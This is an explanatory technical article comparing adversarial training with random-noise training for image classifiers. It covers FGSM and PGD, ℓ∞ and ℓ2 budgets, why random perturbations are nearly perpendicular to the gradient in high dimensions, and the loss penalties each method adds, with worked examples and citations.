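# Adversarial training versus training on random noise

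## What are noise training and adversarial training, and why are they confused?

A classifier is a function that takes in an image or a sentence and returns a probability for each possible label. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these to lower the loss, a score that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Large models can reduce the loss on their training examples almost to zero and still get new examples wrong, which is called overfitting. A regulariser is anything added to training to favour simpler or smoother models over a closer fit to the training data.

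Noise training and adversarial training are regularisers that work on the inputs. Both change each training image slightly, keep its label and train the model on the changed copy, so that it learns to give the same answer at nearby points. In noise training, the change is random and does not depend on the model. Adversarial training searches, within a size limit, for the change that raises the current model's loss the most. It grew out of a discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that neural networks misclassify some images that differ imperceptibly from ones they classify correctly. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and a procedure for producing them an attack.

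### One training loop, two perturbations

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with correct label y, and δ for the change to the input. The two methods then fit side by side:

```
NOISE TRAINING                       ADVERSARIAL TRAINING (one-step)

for each batch (x, y):               for each batch (x, y):
    δ = random draw of size ε            g = gradient of J(θ, x, y) in x

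δ = ε · sign(g)
    update θ to lower J(θ, x+δ, y)       update θ to lower J(θ, x+δ, y)
```

The two methods differ only in how they choose δ. In noise training, δ might be drawn from a uniform or a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In adversarial training, it depends on a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. Ordinary training already computes slopes with respect to the parameters by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from its output, and one more step of the same calculation gives the slopes with respect to the input. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, wrote the procedure as a five-step loop and found that the additional forward and backward pass added roughly 70% to the computing time. More thorough searches for δ take longer. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve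 supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) still ranks adversarial training among the most effective defences against attack, but estimates that it takes around nine times the arithmetic, while additive noise requires almost no extra computation. There would be no reason to do the extra computation if training on noise had the same effect.

The rule in the right-hand column is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

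δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly ε. If a straight line approximates the loss near x and each pixel may move by at most ε, the loss rises most when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction that raises it. FGSM therefore finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final squashing function. For a deep network it finds an approximation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) usually does better by taking several smaller gradient steps and returning to the allowed set after each.

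Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that covers both attacks. Adversarial training aims at

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the data. FGSM and PGD are two ways of attempting the inner maximum. Noise training has the same outer problem, with an average over random δ where the maximum stood.

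Versions of adversarial training differ in whether they also train on clean inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean input and the loss on the FGSM input, while Nøkland trained on perturbed inputs alone, as did Mądry and colleagues. Every version has to recompute the perturbations during training, because the gradient changes with the parameters and a perturbation that raised the loss earlier may no longer do so.

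### Budgets, slopes and curvature

The size limit ε, called the budget, means little without a way to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest entry, ignoring signs, so lecture notes from MIT describe an ℓ∞ budget as a limit on how much each pixel can change. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The ℓ∞ and Euclidean norms can give very different numbers for the same perturbation. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. The noise-training experiments in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) drew noise either from a cube that allowed each number to change by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, or from a ball of Euclidean radius 3.2, 16 or 32. These limits and radii match in order, since uniform noise of at most 0.1 per number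 has a typical Euclidean length of 0.1 × √(3,072/3), which is 3.2. An FGSM perturbation with the same limit is longer, about 5.5, because every number changes by the full 0.1. At the same ε in the ℓ∞ norm, uniform noise is therefore typically shorter than an FGSM perturbation by a factor of √3, apart from any difference in direction. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so its stated size is a typical value.

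For a linear function with weights w, a perturbation δ changes the output by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest possible change is ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, it is ε‖w‖₂. The norm applied to w is the dual of the norm that limits δ, since ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is its own dual. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) extends this relation to neural networks, with the gradient of the loss taking the place of w for small ε.

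A two-variable example holds everything else that the comparison needs. Suppose that changing two inputs by a and b changes the loss by

3a + 4b + 5a² + b².

The gradient at the starting point is (3, 4), with ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ2 norm 5. With ε = 0.1, the largest rise, to first order, is 0.7 under an ℓ∞ limit, at (0.1, 0.1), and 0.5 under an ℓ2 limit, at (0.06, 0.08).

The squared terms represent curvature, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, collects them. Here it has 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, are therefore 10 and 2, and its trace, their sum, is 12. The largest eigenvalue determines how much curvature adds to the loss in the worst direction, which is 5r² for a step of length r. The trace determines the average over all directions, which is r² times the trace, divided by twice the number of inputs,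 or 3r².

On this loss, FGSM picks (0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.76. Noise that moves each input by plus or minus 0.1 with equal probability lands on one of four corners, where the loss changes by 0.76, 0.16, −0.04 or −0.64. The average change is 0.06, which comes only from the curvature because the slopes cancel. At two of the four corners the loss falls, so the noisy input is easier than the original. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that in real networks, too, random noise lowers the training objective in many cases.

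### Where the confusion comes from

Much of the confusion arises because adversarial perturbations can look like random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The perturbation raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though a human observer would not readily connect its pattern with either digit.

So people call the adversarial perturbation noise. Heidelberg University's blog post *Adversarial Training* (2019) describes it as "a specific layer of noise". *Adversarial Ladder Networks* (2016) reports experiments with "adversarial noise" and Gaussian noise in the same network. *Comparing effectiveness of regularization methods on text classification* (Lee, Yim and colleagues, 2024) uses "adversarial noise" in its definition of adversarial training. Training with random noise also gets called adversarial training. *May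 the Noise be with you* (Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues, 2023), subtitled *Adversarial Training without Adversarial Examples*, uses Gaussian noise inside the network's first layer. It also calls the budget of adversarial training its "noise magnitude". The paper reports robustness similar to that of adversarial training, but its method differs from the left-hand loop above. It calculates how the noise spreads through the layers and adds a term to the loss that rewards a high probability of the correct label outscoring the others, so the result is poor evidence about plain noise on the inputs.

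Taken literally, the word is wrong. Nøkland points out that his method involves no randomness beyond the initial weights and the shuffling of the data, whereas noise injection is random by definition. Compute the FGSM perturbation twice for one image and one set of weights and the answer is the same both times. (PGD can start from a random point, but gradients supply the steps that follow.)

A better reason for the confusion is that both methods push the model towards giving similar outputs at neighbouring inputs. Lee and colleagues write that random noise "has similar effects, smoothing the distribution", which on its own makes the methods sound like variants of one another. In the next sentence, they add that adversarial perturbations regularise better because they follow the direction in which the model is vulnerable. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explain in *Virtual Adversarial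 Training* that random noise smooths the model equally in all directions, which often leaves it exposed in the one direction where its output is most sensitive.

The literature also groups the two methods together. *Parametric Noise Injection* (He, 2019) describes Gaussian noise during training as a regulariser and notes that other researchers treat adversarial examples as a matter of both robustness and regularisation. The methods are also mathematically related. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) starts from a robust training problem in which the distribution of perturbations can be chosen. If that distribution is fixed in advance, the problem reduces to random data augmentation. The same work finds that the best distribution is neither Gaussian nor equal in all directions, so fixing it in advance gives a worse solution to the robust training problem.

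The most quotable source of the misconception is the paper that introduced FGSM, in which Goodfellow and colleagues remark that adversarial training can be interpreted as minimising an upper bound on the expected cost over inputs with uniform noise between −ε and ε. This is correct, since a maximum is never below an average over the same set, but the bound can be far above the average. In the two-variable example, the maximum is 0.76 and the average under uniform noise is 0.02. In the next paragraph, Goodfellow and colleagues call zero-mean noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples", but people who quote the first remark usually leave this one out.

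Goodfellow also wrote a list of myths and corrections for a general audience, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, on the website KDnuggets. One of the myths is that standard regularisation could easily solve the problem. He replies that he and his colleagues had tried several standard techniques without success, including training with noise or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). He gives no figures there, but the 2014 paper gives figures for control networks trained on noise.

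Adversarial training produces cleaner saliency maps, which are pictures of how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. Gong and colleagues anticipated that readers might credit this to the mere addition of noise, so they trained a network with Gaussian noise. Judged by eye, its maps were less speckled than those of an ordinary network but much worse than those from adversarial training.

### What "weaker" can mean

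The claim that noise is the weaker regulariser is ambiguous, and much of the argument about it comes from confusing two measurements. Clean error is the error rate on unmodified test inputs, which is usually what people care about when they discuss regularisation. Adversarial error is the error rate on test inputs modified by a named attack. Goodfellow and colleagues measured both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training modestly reduced the already low clean error of a large network, from 1.14% to an average of 0.782%, but it greatly reduced the same kind of network's error under the FGSM attack, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

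A method can be the stronger defence against attack but the weaker regulariser, in the ordinary sense of improving generalisation. On CIFAR-10, Nøkland found that adversarial training lowered the clean error of a convolutional network from 14.50% to 13.62% with one way of preparing the images, but raised it from 15.65% to 17.09% with another. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) reports that pure adversarial training gave very deep networks strong resistance to attack but less improvement in generalisation.

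The term "robustness" is also ambiguous. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), it means performance on test images with random noise and no attacker involved. Noise training does well by that measure. Adding noise to as little as 5% of the training data substantially lowered the loss on a fully noisy test set.

The two methods can be compared at equal budget or after tuning. An equal-budget comparison gives both the same ε in the same norm, which isolates the effect of direction. A tuned comparison gives each method the ε that works best for it on held-out data, which is more useful to someone choosing between them. Noise can usually use a larger ε because it raises the loss less per unit of length. In the two-variable example, coin-flip noise needs an ε of about 0.36 to raise the loss by 0.76 on average, and a practitioner could use that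 much. But all of that increase comes from curvature, while nearly all of the increase from FGSM comes from slope, so noise with a larger ε can raise the loss as much as FGSM does and still put a different kind of pressure on the model.

Published experiments sometimes match some settings across the two methods and tune others separately. Miyato and colleagues chose each method's settings separately, by validation error, in their MNIST benchmark. In another experiment, they used the same perturbation budget, ε = 2.0, for virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels, and for a version with random directions. Most of the other settings favoured the random version, which had its best penalty weight (7, against 1 for virtual adversarial training) and averaged nine random draws at each update.

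## How far does random noise move a model's output, compared with an adversarial perturbation?

The comparison can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, which picks a label by whether a weighted sum of the inputs, the score w·x, is above or below a threshold. An adversary who can change each input by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit) can move the score of any image by ε‖w‖₁, by setting δᵢ, the change to input i, to ε times the sign of wᵢ.

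If a coin flip decides the sign of each δᵢ, each product wᵢδᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so their sum, the change in the score, averages zero. Squaring this sum gives a term ε²wᵢ² for each i, plus cross terms, such as those in w₁w₂δ₁δ₂, that average zero because the flips are independent. The expected square is therefore ε²‖w‖₂², and the typical size of the change, measured by its standard deviation, is ε‖w‖₂. At the same ε, the adversary moves the score ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far as random signs typically do.

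An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.25. The adversary moves the score by 784 × 0.25m = 196m. Changing each pixel by 0.25 with a random sign typically moves it by √784 × 0.25m = 7m, which is 28 times less. The sum of so many random signs closely follows a bell curve, so about 95% of draws move the score by less than 14m. A draw matches the adversary only if all 784 signs are right, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding the worst case here. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 typically moves the score even less, by about 4m, because most pixels change by less than 0.25.

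The same sum for larger images, with ε still at 0.25, gives:

| Input | Numbers (d) | Adversary | Random signs, typically | Ratio (√d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 | 784 | 196m | 7m | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32×3 | 3,072 | 768m | 14m | 55 |
| Common ImageNet size, 224×224×3 | 150,528 | 37,632m | 97m | 388 |

Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, which changes how far random noise and an adversarial perturbation each move the output, but not the ratio between them. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) considers a linear output whose initial weights have variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. The average weight magnitude shrinks like 1/√d, but an ℓ∞ attack adds up d of them, so its effect grows like ε√d. Noise of size ε with random signs moves the output by about ε regardless of d, because ‖w‖₂ is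 close to 1.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient

When the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited to ε, the adversary steps along w and moves the score by ε‖w‖₂. A random step of the same length moves it by ε‖w‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the step and w. The squared cosines between any direction and the d coordinate axes add up to 1, and a random direction favors no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. This is still true if we rotate the axes so that one lies along w. The cosine with w is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and the random step typically moves the score by about ε‖w‖₂/√d.

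With 784 inputs, the overlap is typically 1/28, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. With 150,528 inputs, it is typically 1/388, and the angle is within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle. In high-dimensional space, two independently chosen directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so nearly all of a random perturbation's length lies in directions that don't change a linear score.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained more loosely why noise is inefficient. They described it as having "zero mean and zero covariance" and reasoned that, since its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero, the noise will often have essentially no effect. Zero covariance here has to mean zero covariance between different pixels, because a covariance matrix of all zeros would mean there was no noise. The expected dot product is zero, but the dot product's expected square is ε²‖w‖₂², so individual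 draws do move the score. Since δ and −δ are equally likely and have opposite effects, about half of all draws lower a linear loss, and over many draws the rises and falls cancel.

Random noise is inefficient because the model has many inputs. A zero mean would not make it inefficient by itself. With a single input, a perturbation whose sign is set by a coin flip also averages zero, yet half the draws are the worst case.

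### When the gap narrows

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the gap also depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all the weights are the same size. With two inputs, it is therefore at most √2, or about 1.41. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, point out that a classifier that reads only one input makes the problem effectively one-dimensional. They also show that the ratio approaches √(2/π) × √d, or about 0.8√d, for a weight vector that points in a random direction.

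Measurements of real networks fall between these extremes. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* reports the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 lengths of attacks along the gradient, for networks that each tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. For the nine networks that distinguish aeroplanes from something else, dividing one average by the other gives 33 to 35. Perfectly even gradients would give 55, and random ones about 44. So the gradients of these networks are somewhat concentrated, as the paper itself notes of the attacks, but an ℓ∞ adversary would still have an advantage of more than thirty to one over random signs. (A ratio of averages is only a rough guide to the average ratio.)

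Under an ℓ2 budget, the ratio of the adversarial change in output to the random one is √d for every w, even if w is concentrated in a few entries. If w has one large entry, an ℓ2 adversary can put the whole budget there, while random noise of the same length still spreads over all d inputs.

Noise can also line up with the gradient by accident. Franceschi and colleagues allow for Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that the variances add up to 1. The factor √d then becomes ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂, which falls to 1 if all the noise lies along w. They tested uneven noise on VGG-19, an image-recognition network, by adding it only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. The amount needed to change the label was approximately ½√d to 2√d times the smallest attack, but it exceeded this range for some images with a lot of white. They suspect this happened because white pixels are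 often background, so the noise was not independent of the directions the network responds to.

### From a linear score to a curved boundary

Deep networks are not linear, and noise large enough to change a label may move the input far enough for the nonlinearity to matter. Researchers therefore usually ask how long a perturbation has to be to reach the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Let r be the shortest distance from an image to that surface. If the surface is flat, a step in a random direction has to be longer than r by a factor of one over the overlap, so its length is typically about r√d.

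The exact factor depends on how often the noise has to change the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example in which r stays at 0.1 as the number of inputs, d, grows. At d = 2,500, noise must be at least 15r to change the label in 1% of draws. This is less than √d = 50 because the 1% of draws with the most overlap have more than twice the typical amount.

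*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries. It also introduced semi-random noise, which lies between random and adversarial perturbations. An adversary searches for the shortest successful perturbation that combines only k randomly chosen directions. With k = 1 this is random noise of adjustable length, and with k = d it is an ordinary attack. On average, the k directions capture k/d of the gradient's squared length, so the slope within them is √(k/d) of the full slope, and the perturbation must be √(d/k) times as long as an ordinary attack's.

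For linear classifiers, their theorem states that with high probability the restricted adversary's perturbation has a length r_k satisfying

√ζ₁ · √(d/k) · r ≤ r_k ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/k) · r.

The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on k and on the chosen probability of failure, but not on d. In the setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once k reaches 250. The range is unavoidably much wider at k = 1, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away.

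For a curved boundary between two classes, they measure curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary, find the largest ball that touches it there while staying inside one class's region. Do the same on the other side and keep the smaller ball. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. If

κ ≤ 0.2k / (ζ₂ · r · d),

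the bounds for the linear case still hold, with the lower one multiplied by a number no smaller than 0.875 and the upper one by a number no larger than 1.45.

A rough calculation explains why d appears in this condition. A perturbation of length r√(d/k) runs mostly parallel to the boundary, and over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away by about r²d/(2kR). The flat approximation holds only if this bend is small compared with r, which means R must be large compared with rd/2k. The theorem requires R to be at least 5rd/k, which limits the bend to about a tenth of r. This is very demanding for purely random noise, where k = 1. With 150,528 inputs, the radius must be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary, and more when ζ₂ is set to its true value.

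With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby competing class, so the corners where these boundaries meet can be arbitrarily sharp.

### Do real networks follow the theorem?

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/k) rule on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each and a new random subspace for every image. When k is a hundredth of d, the rule predicts a factor of 10. The measured averages were about 10.4 for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 11 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The agreement was even closer for larger subspaces.

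Even a limited search recovers much of the adversary's advantage over random noise. An adversary restricted to a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than an unrestricted adversary does. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a perturbation built entirely from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. It was invisible but made the network classify the image as a pineapple. They acknowledge that these directions were not truly random.

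Their averages stop at k = d/100, so they reveal little about purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues show only one example of that, a photograph of a cauliflower on which the noise needed to fool the network is plainly visible. Franceschi and colleagues provide better evidence. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest amount of uniform noise that changed VGG-19's label in 1.5% of draws. A formula proportional to √d, with a constant they had fitted to a linear classifier on MNIST, accurately predicted the results in every norm they tried. Under ℓ∞, it predicts that this amount of noise is about 0.41√d times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, or roughly 158 times for a 224×224 colour image.

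Storing an image with fewer levels of colour changes each pixel by a rounding error, which behaves much like uniform noise. Franceschi and colleagues used the formula to predict that most photographs would keep their label after heavy rounding. On 8,000 ImageNet images, they found that about 3 bits were often enough to keep the label, even though the rounding visibly damaged the picture.

Whether real boundaries meet the curvature condition is less certain. Fawzi and colleagues considered κ too difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. These looked nearly straight except at corners. The curvature in one set of slices was low enough for subspaces of about d/1,000 dimensions, which is still far more than a single direction. Slices along random directions could also miss sharp bends elsewhere.

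Such bends do exist. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions but significantly curved in a very few, which different images share. A real network may therefore break the condition on κ, which depends on the sharpest bend anywhere, and still follow the √d rule, because a random direction has only a small component along those few. Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker condition that fits this finding better. The boundary need not be smooth and only has to lie between two parallel planes near the image, with a small proportion of exceptions allowed.

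*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that moving an image along the flat directions leaves its class scores unchanged over a wide range of distances, and that the strongly curved directions carry the information about the image's class. Florian Tramèr and colleagues found only about 50 adversarial directions, according to the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018). On average, random noise in d dimensions puts only 50/d of its squared length into any 50 perpendicular directions.

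*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) presented what it calls the first comprehensive measurement of boundary curvature in nonlinear networks. Greater curvature was associated with greater vulnerability to attack. Boundaries were also close to natural inputs within large subspaces, which is consistent with the semi-random theorem.

### Why a classifier can look stable

The √d rule describes typical noise. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* adds a bound on how often noise of a given size succeeds. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R around it, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

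½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as large as the smallest attack, this is about one in ten million.

The same paper shows that a classifier can be accurate, easy to attack and stable under noise at once. In its simplest model, two classes are drawn from overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between their centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given flat slice through its centre. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, but only about as far from it as the centre of its ball. As the dimension d grows, the probability that a point is labelled correctly and the probability that a small attack succeeds both approach 1, while the probability that noise of a fixed Euclidean size changes the label approaches zero. The paper extends the analysis to curved boundaries with limited slope.

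Its experiments show the effect of dimension, though less clearly than the bound suggests. The researchers gave each image 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the smallest attack they had found. At least one changed the label for 57% of the vulnerable test images in Fashion-MNIST (784 inputs), 41% in CIFAR-10 (3,072) and around 2% in ImageNet (150,528). The CIFAR-10 figure is far above what the bound allows. But the attacks searched only along the gradient at the original image, so the true distance to the boundary may be shorter than the attack. If the boundary is flat, a distance of about 0.6 times the attack's length would be enough to explain the result.

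If the classes have no gap between them, noise of a fixed size can still push points across the boundary in high dimensions. The paper's example is a ball cut in half, with one class on each side of the cut. A typical point is only about 1/√d from the boundary, and the part of the noise that points across the boundary shrinks at the same rate. Random noise can therefore still reach the boundary, although the adversary keeps the same √d advantage.

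## What penalty does each method add to the training loss?

Noise training minimises the average loss over all the random draws, and the difference between this average and the clean loss acts as a penalty. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there, gives the penalty for both noise training and adversarial training.

### The two expansions

Near a training input x, a small change δ brings the loss to approximately

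J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is the Hessian. The last term is half the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of inputs i and j.

Suppose the noise is independent from input to input, with mean zero and variance σ². The first-order term g·δ then averages zero. In the curvature term, the products δᵢδⱼ of two different inputs also average zero, while each δᵢ² averages σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian is left:

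average loss under noise ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2) · trace(H).

An adversary picks one δ, so nothing cancels. The first-order term reaches ε times the dual norm of the gradient:

worst loss within the budget ≈ J(x) + ε‖g‖∗,

where ‖g‖∗ is ‖g‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget and ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget. Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, halves this penalty. As *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* points out, the ℓ2 version is an old regulariser. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1991 under the name double backpropagation, hoping that less sensitive networks would generalise better.

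For small perturbations, the adversary's first-order term is larger than the noise penalty because it shrinks in proportion to ε, while the noise penalty shrinks with ε². On the two-variable loss 3a + 4b + 5a² + b², coin-flip noise of ±0.1 adds 0.06 on average, while the adversary's first-order term is 0.7, about 12 times as much. At ±0.01, the noise adds 0.0006 and the first-order term is 0.07, about 117 times as much.

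This argument applies only when the gradient is nonzero. In virtual adversarial training, the first-order term is zero by construction, so the comparison is between the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace. The expansion can also fail at a realistic ε, where higher-order terms may dominate. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* acknowledges this possibility, but its experiments suggest that the first-order term dominates in practice.

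The trace of the Hessian can look unrelated to the gradient, but for the usual classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the two are closely linked. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, split the Hessian of this loss into two parts. One part is the gradient multiplied by itself, ggᵀ, whose trace is ‖g‖₂². The other is minus the Hessian of the correct label's probability, divided by that probability. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, averaging this second part over the labels gives minus the sum of the Hessians of all the class probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1 everywhere, so the sum is zero, and noise adds on average

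(σ²/2) · ‖g‖₂².

Near a well-calibrated solution, both methods penalise the gradient of the loss, g. For an ℓ2 budget, the adversarial penalty is ε‖g‖₂, and noise of the same typical length (σ² = ε²/d) adds (ε‖g‖₂)²/(2d). If ε‖g‖₂ is 0.1 and there are d = 784 inputs, the adversarial penalty is 0.1 and the noise penalty is about 0.0000064. Because the noise penalty is squared, it also pushes on the gradient less as the gradient shrinks during training, whereas the adversarial penalty pushes equally hard on small and large gradients.

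### Bishop's theorem

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, had found a squared-slope penalty long before, by a different route. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty on the squared derivatives of the fitted function, which favours smooth functions. Bishop started from a network with output f(x), a target y and the squared error ½(f(x) − y)². He expanded the network's output in powers of the noise, substituted the result into the error and averaged. To second order, the noise adds

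(σ²/2) · Σᵢ [ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − y) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ].

This is (σ²/2) trace(H) again, with the trace separated into a part from the network's slopes and a part from its curvature. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second part. It appears to be a slip, and does no harm because that part later drops out.)

The sign of the curvature part depends on whether the output is above or below the target, and the part has no lower limit. Minimising the expanded loss directly could therefore push it towards minus infinity, even though the true noisy loss is an average of squares and can never be negative. The gradient of the curvature part with respect to the weights also takes a lot of computation.

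Bishop's main step was to show that this part doesn't matter at the minimum. Without noise, the function with the lowest expected squared error returns, at each x, the average of all the targets that occur there. A small amount of noise moves the minimiser away from that average by something of order σ². So at the minimum, f(x) − y averages to order σ² over the targets at x. The awkward part already carries a factor of σ², which makes its contribution of order σ⁴, and Bishop could drop it. What remains is

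(σ²/2) · Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

averaged over the data, which is never negative and involves only first derivatives. Individual residuals can be large, as they are when the targets are scattered. Only their average at each x has to be small. The same argument works for cross-entropy, the classification loss, where each squared slope is divided by f(1 − f).

The theorem requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. It applies only at the minimum. Elsewhere the full and simplified penalties differ, so the theorem doesn't describe networks during training or those whose training stops early. Real training sets also usually contain each image only once, with one label, so a very flexible network can keep the small-noise penalty low by being flat at the training images and steep between them.

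The title of Bishop's paper tells us what kind of regulariser small noise is, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of how well noise regularises. The penalty's strength is σ², which is tiny when the noise has the length of a typical attack. Bishop suggested minimising the simplified penalty directly as an alternative to adding noise. In a technical report of the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, he argued that explicit regularisation should be the method of choice for most practical applications.

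Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, tested how well a version of the second-order penalty accounts for the effect of Gaussian noise added to a network's input and every hidden layer. They kept the part that depends on first derivatives of the network and treated everything else as a remainder. In six-layer networks, the penalty exceeded the remainder for every batch before training, at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and through the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the penalty in place of the noise. The loss on test images followed nearly the same course as with real noise at a variance of 0.1. These results are good support for the expansion, though a remainder smaller than the penalty need not be negligible, and noise in the hidden layers contributes to both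 the penalty and the remainder.

### Linear regression

For a linear model no approximation is necessary. Linear regression predicts w·x, and its loss is r², where r = y − w·x is the residual, the part of the target that the prediction misses. A perturbation δ turns the residual into r − w·δ. Under noise the cross term −2r(w·δ) averages zero, and the average loss is

r² + σ²‖w‖₂².

Statisticians call this ridge regression. The formula holds for noise of any size, since a squared linear function has no derivatives beyond the second.

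An adversary with an ℓ2 budget can move the prediction by ε‖w‖₂ in either direction and chooses the one that enlarges the residual. The loss becomes

(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove this for any norm, with the dual norm of w in place of ‖w‖₂. Take a residual of 0.1, weights of length 1, a budget of 0.5 and 784 inputs:

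| Perturbation | Added to the loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| Noise as long as the attack (σ² = ε²/d) | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |
| Noise with σ = ε | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| ℓ2 adversary | 0.10 + 0.25 | 0.36 |

At equal length, the adversary adds about 1,100 times as much to the loss as the noise does. Most of the adversary's increase is the quadratic part, 0.25, which is exactly d = 784 times the noise penalty. (The first-order part, 0.10, is the smaller one here because ε‖w‖₂ is more than twice the residual. With ε = 0.05 it would be four times the quadratic part.)

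Raising σ to ε makes the noise √784 = 28 times longer, increasing its length from 0.5 to about 14, and the quadratic parts of the two penalties then match. Much of the weakness of noise at equal budget therefore comes from its scale, and for a linear model, increasing the noise could fix this.

### What more noise cannot supply

Adversarial training adds the term 2ε|r|‖w‖₂, which noise training does not produce at any σ. This term makes the adversarial penalty grow with the size of the residual, while the ridge penalty from noise training is the same for every example.

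An identity in Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, helps to show what this does. They rewrite the adversarial loss as a ridge regression that repeatedly recalculates its own settings. Written for linear regression, each round multiplies an example's squared residual by

1 + ε‖w‖₂/|r|

and uses a ridge coefficient of

ε² + ε · (average |r|)/‖w‖₂.

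In the worked example, the multiplier is 6 and the coefficient is 0.3, which gives 6 × 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.36, as before. When the targets are noisier, the residuals are larger and the ridge coefficient rises automatically, whereas with ordinary ridge regression or noise training, someone has to choose a larger penalty.

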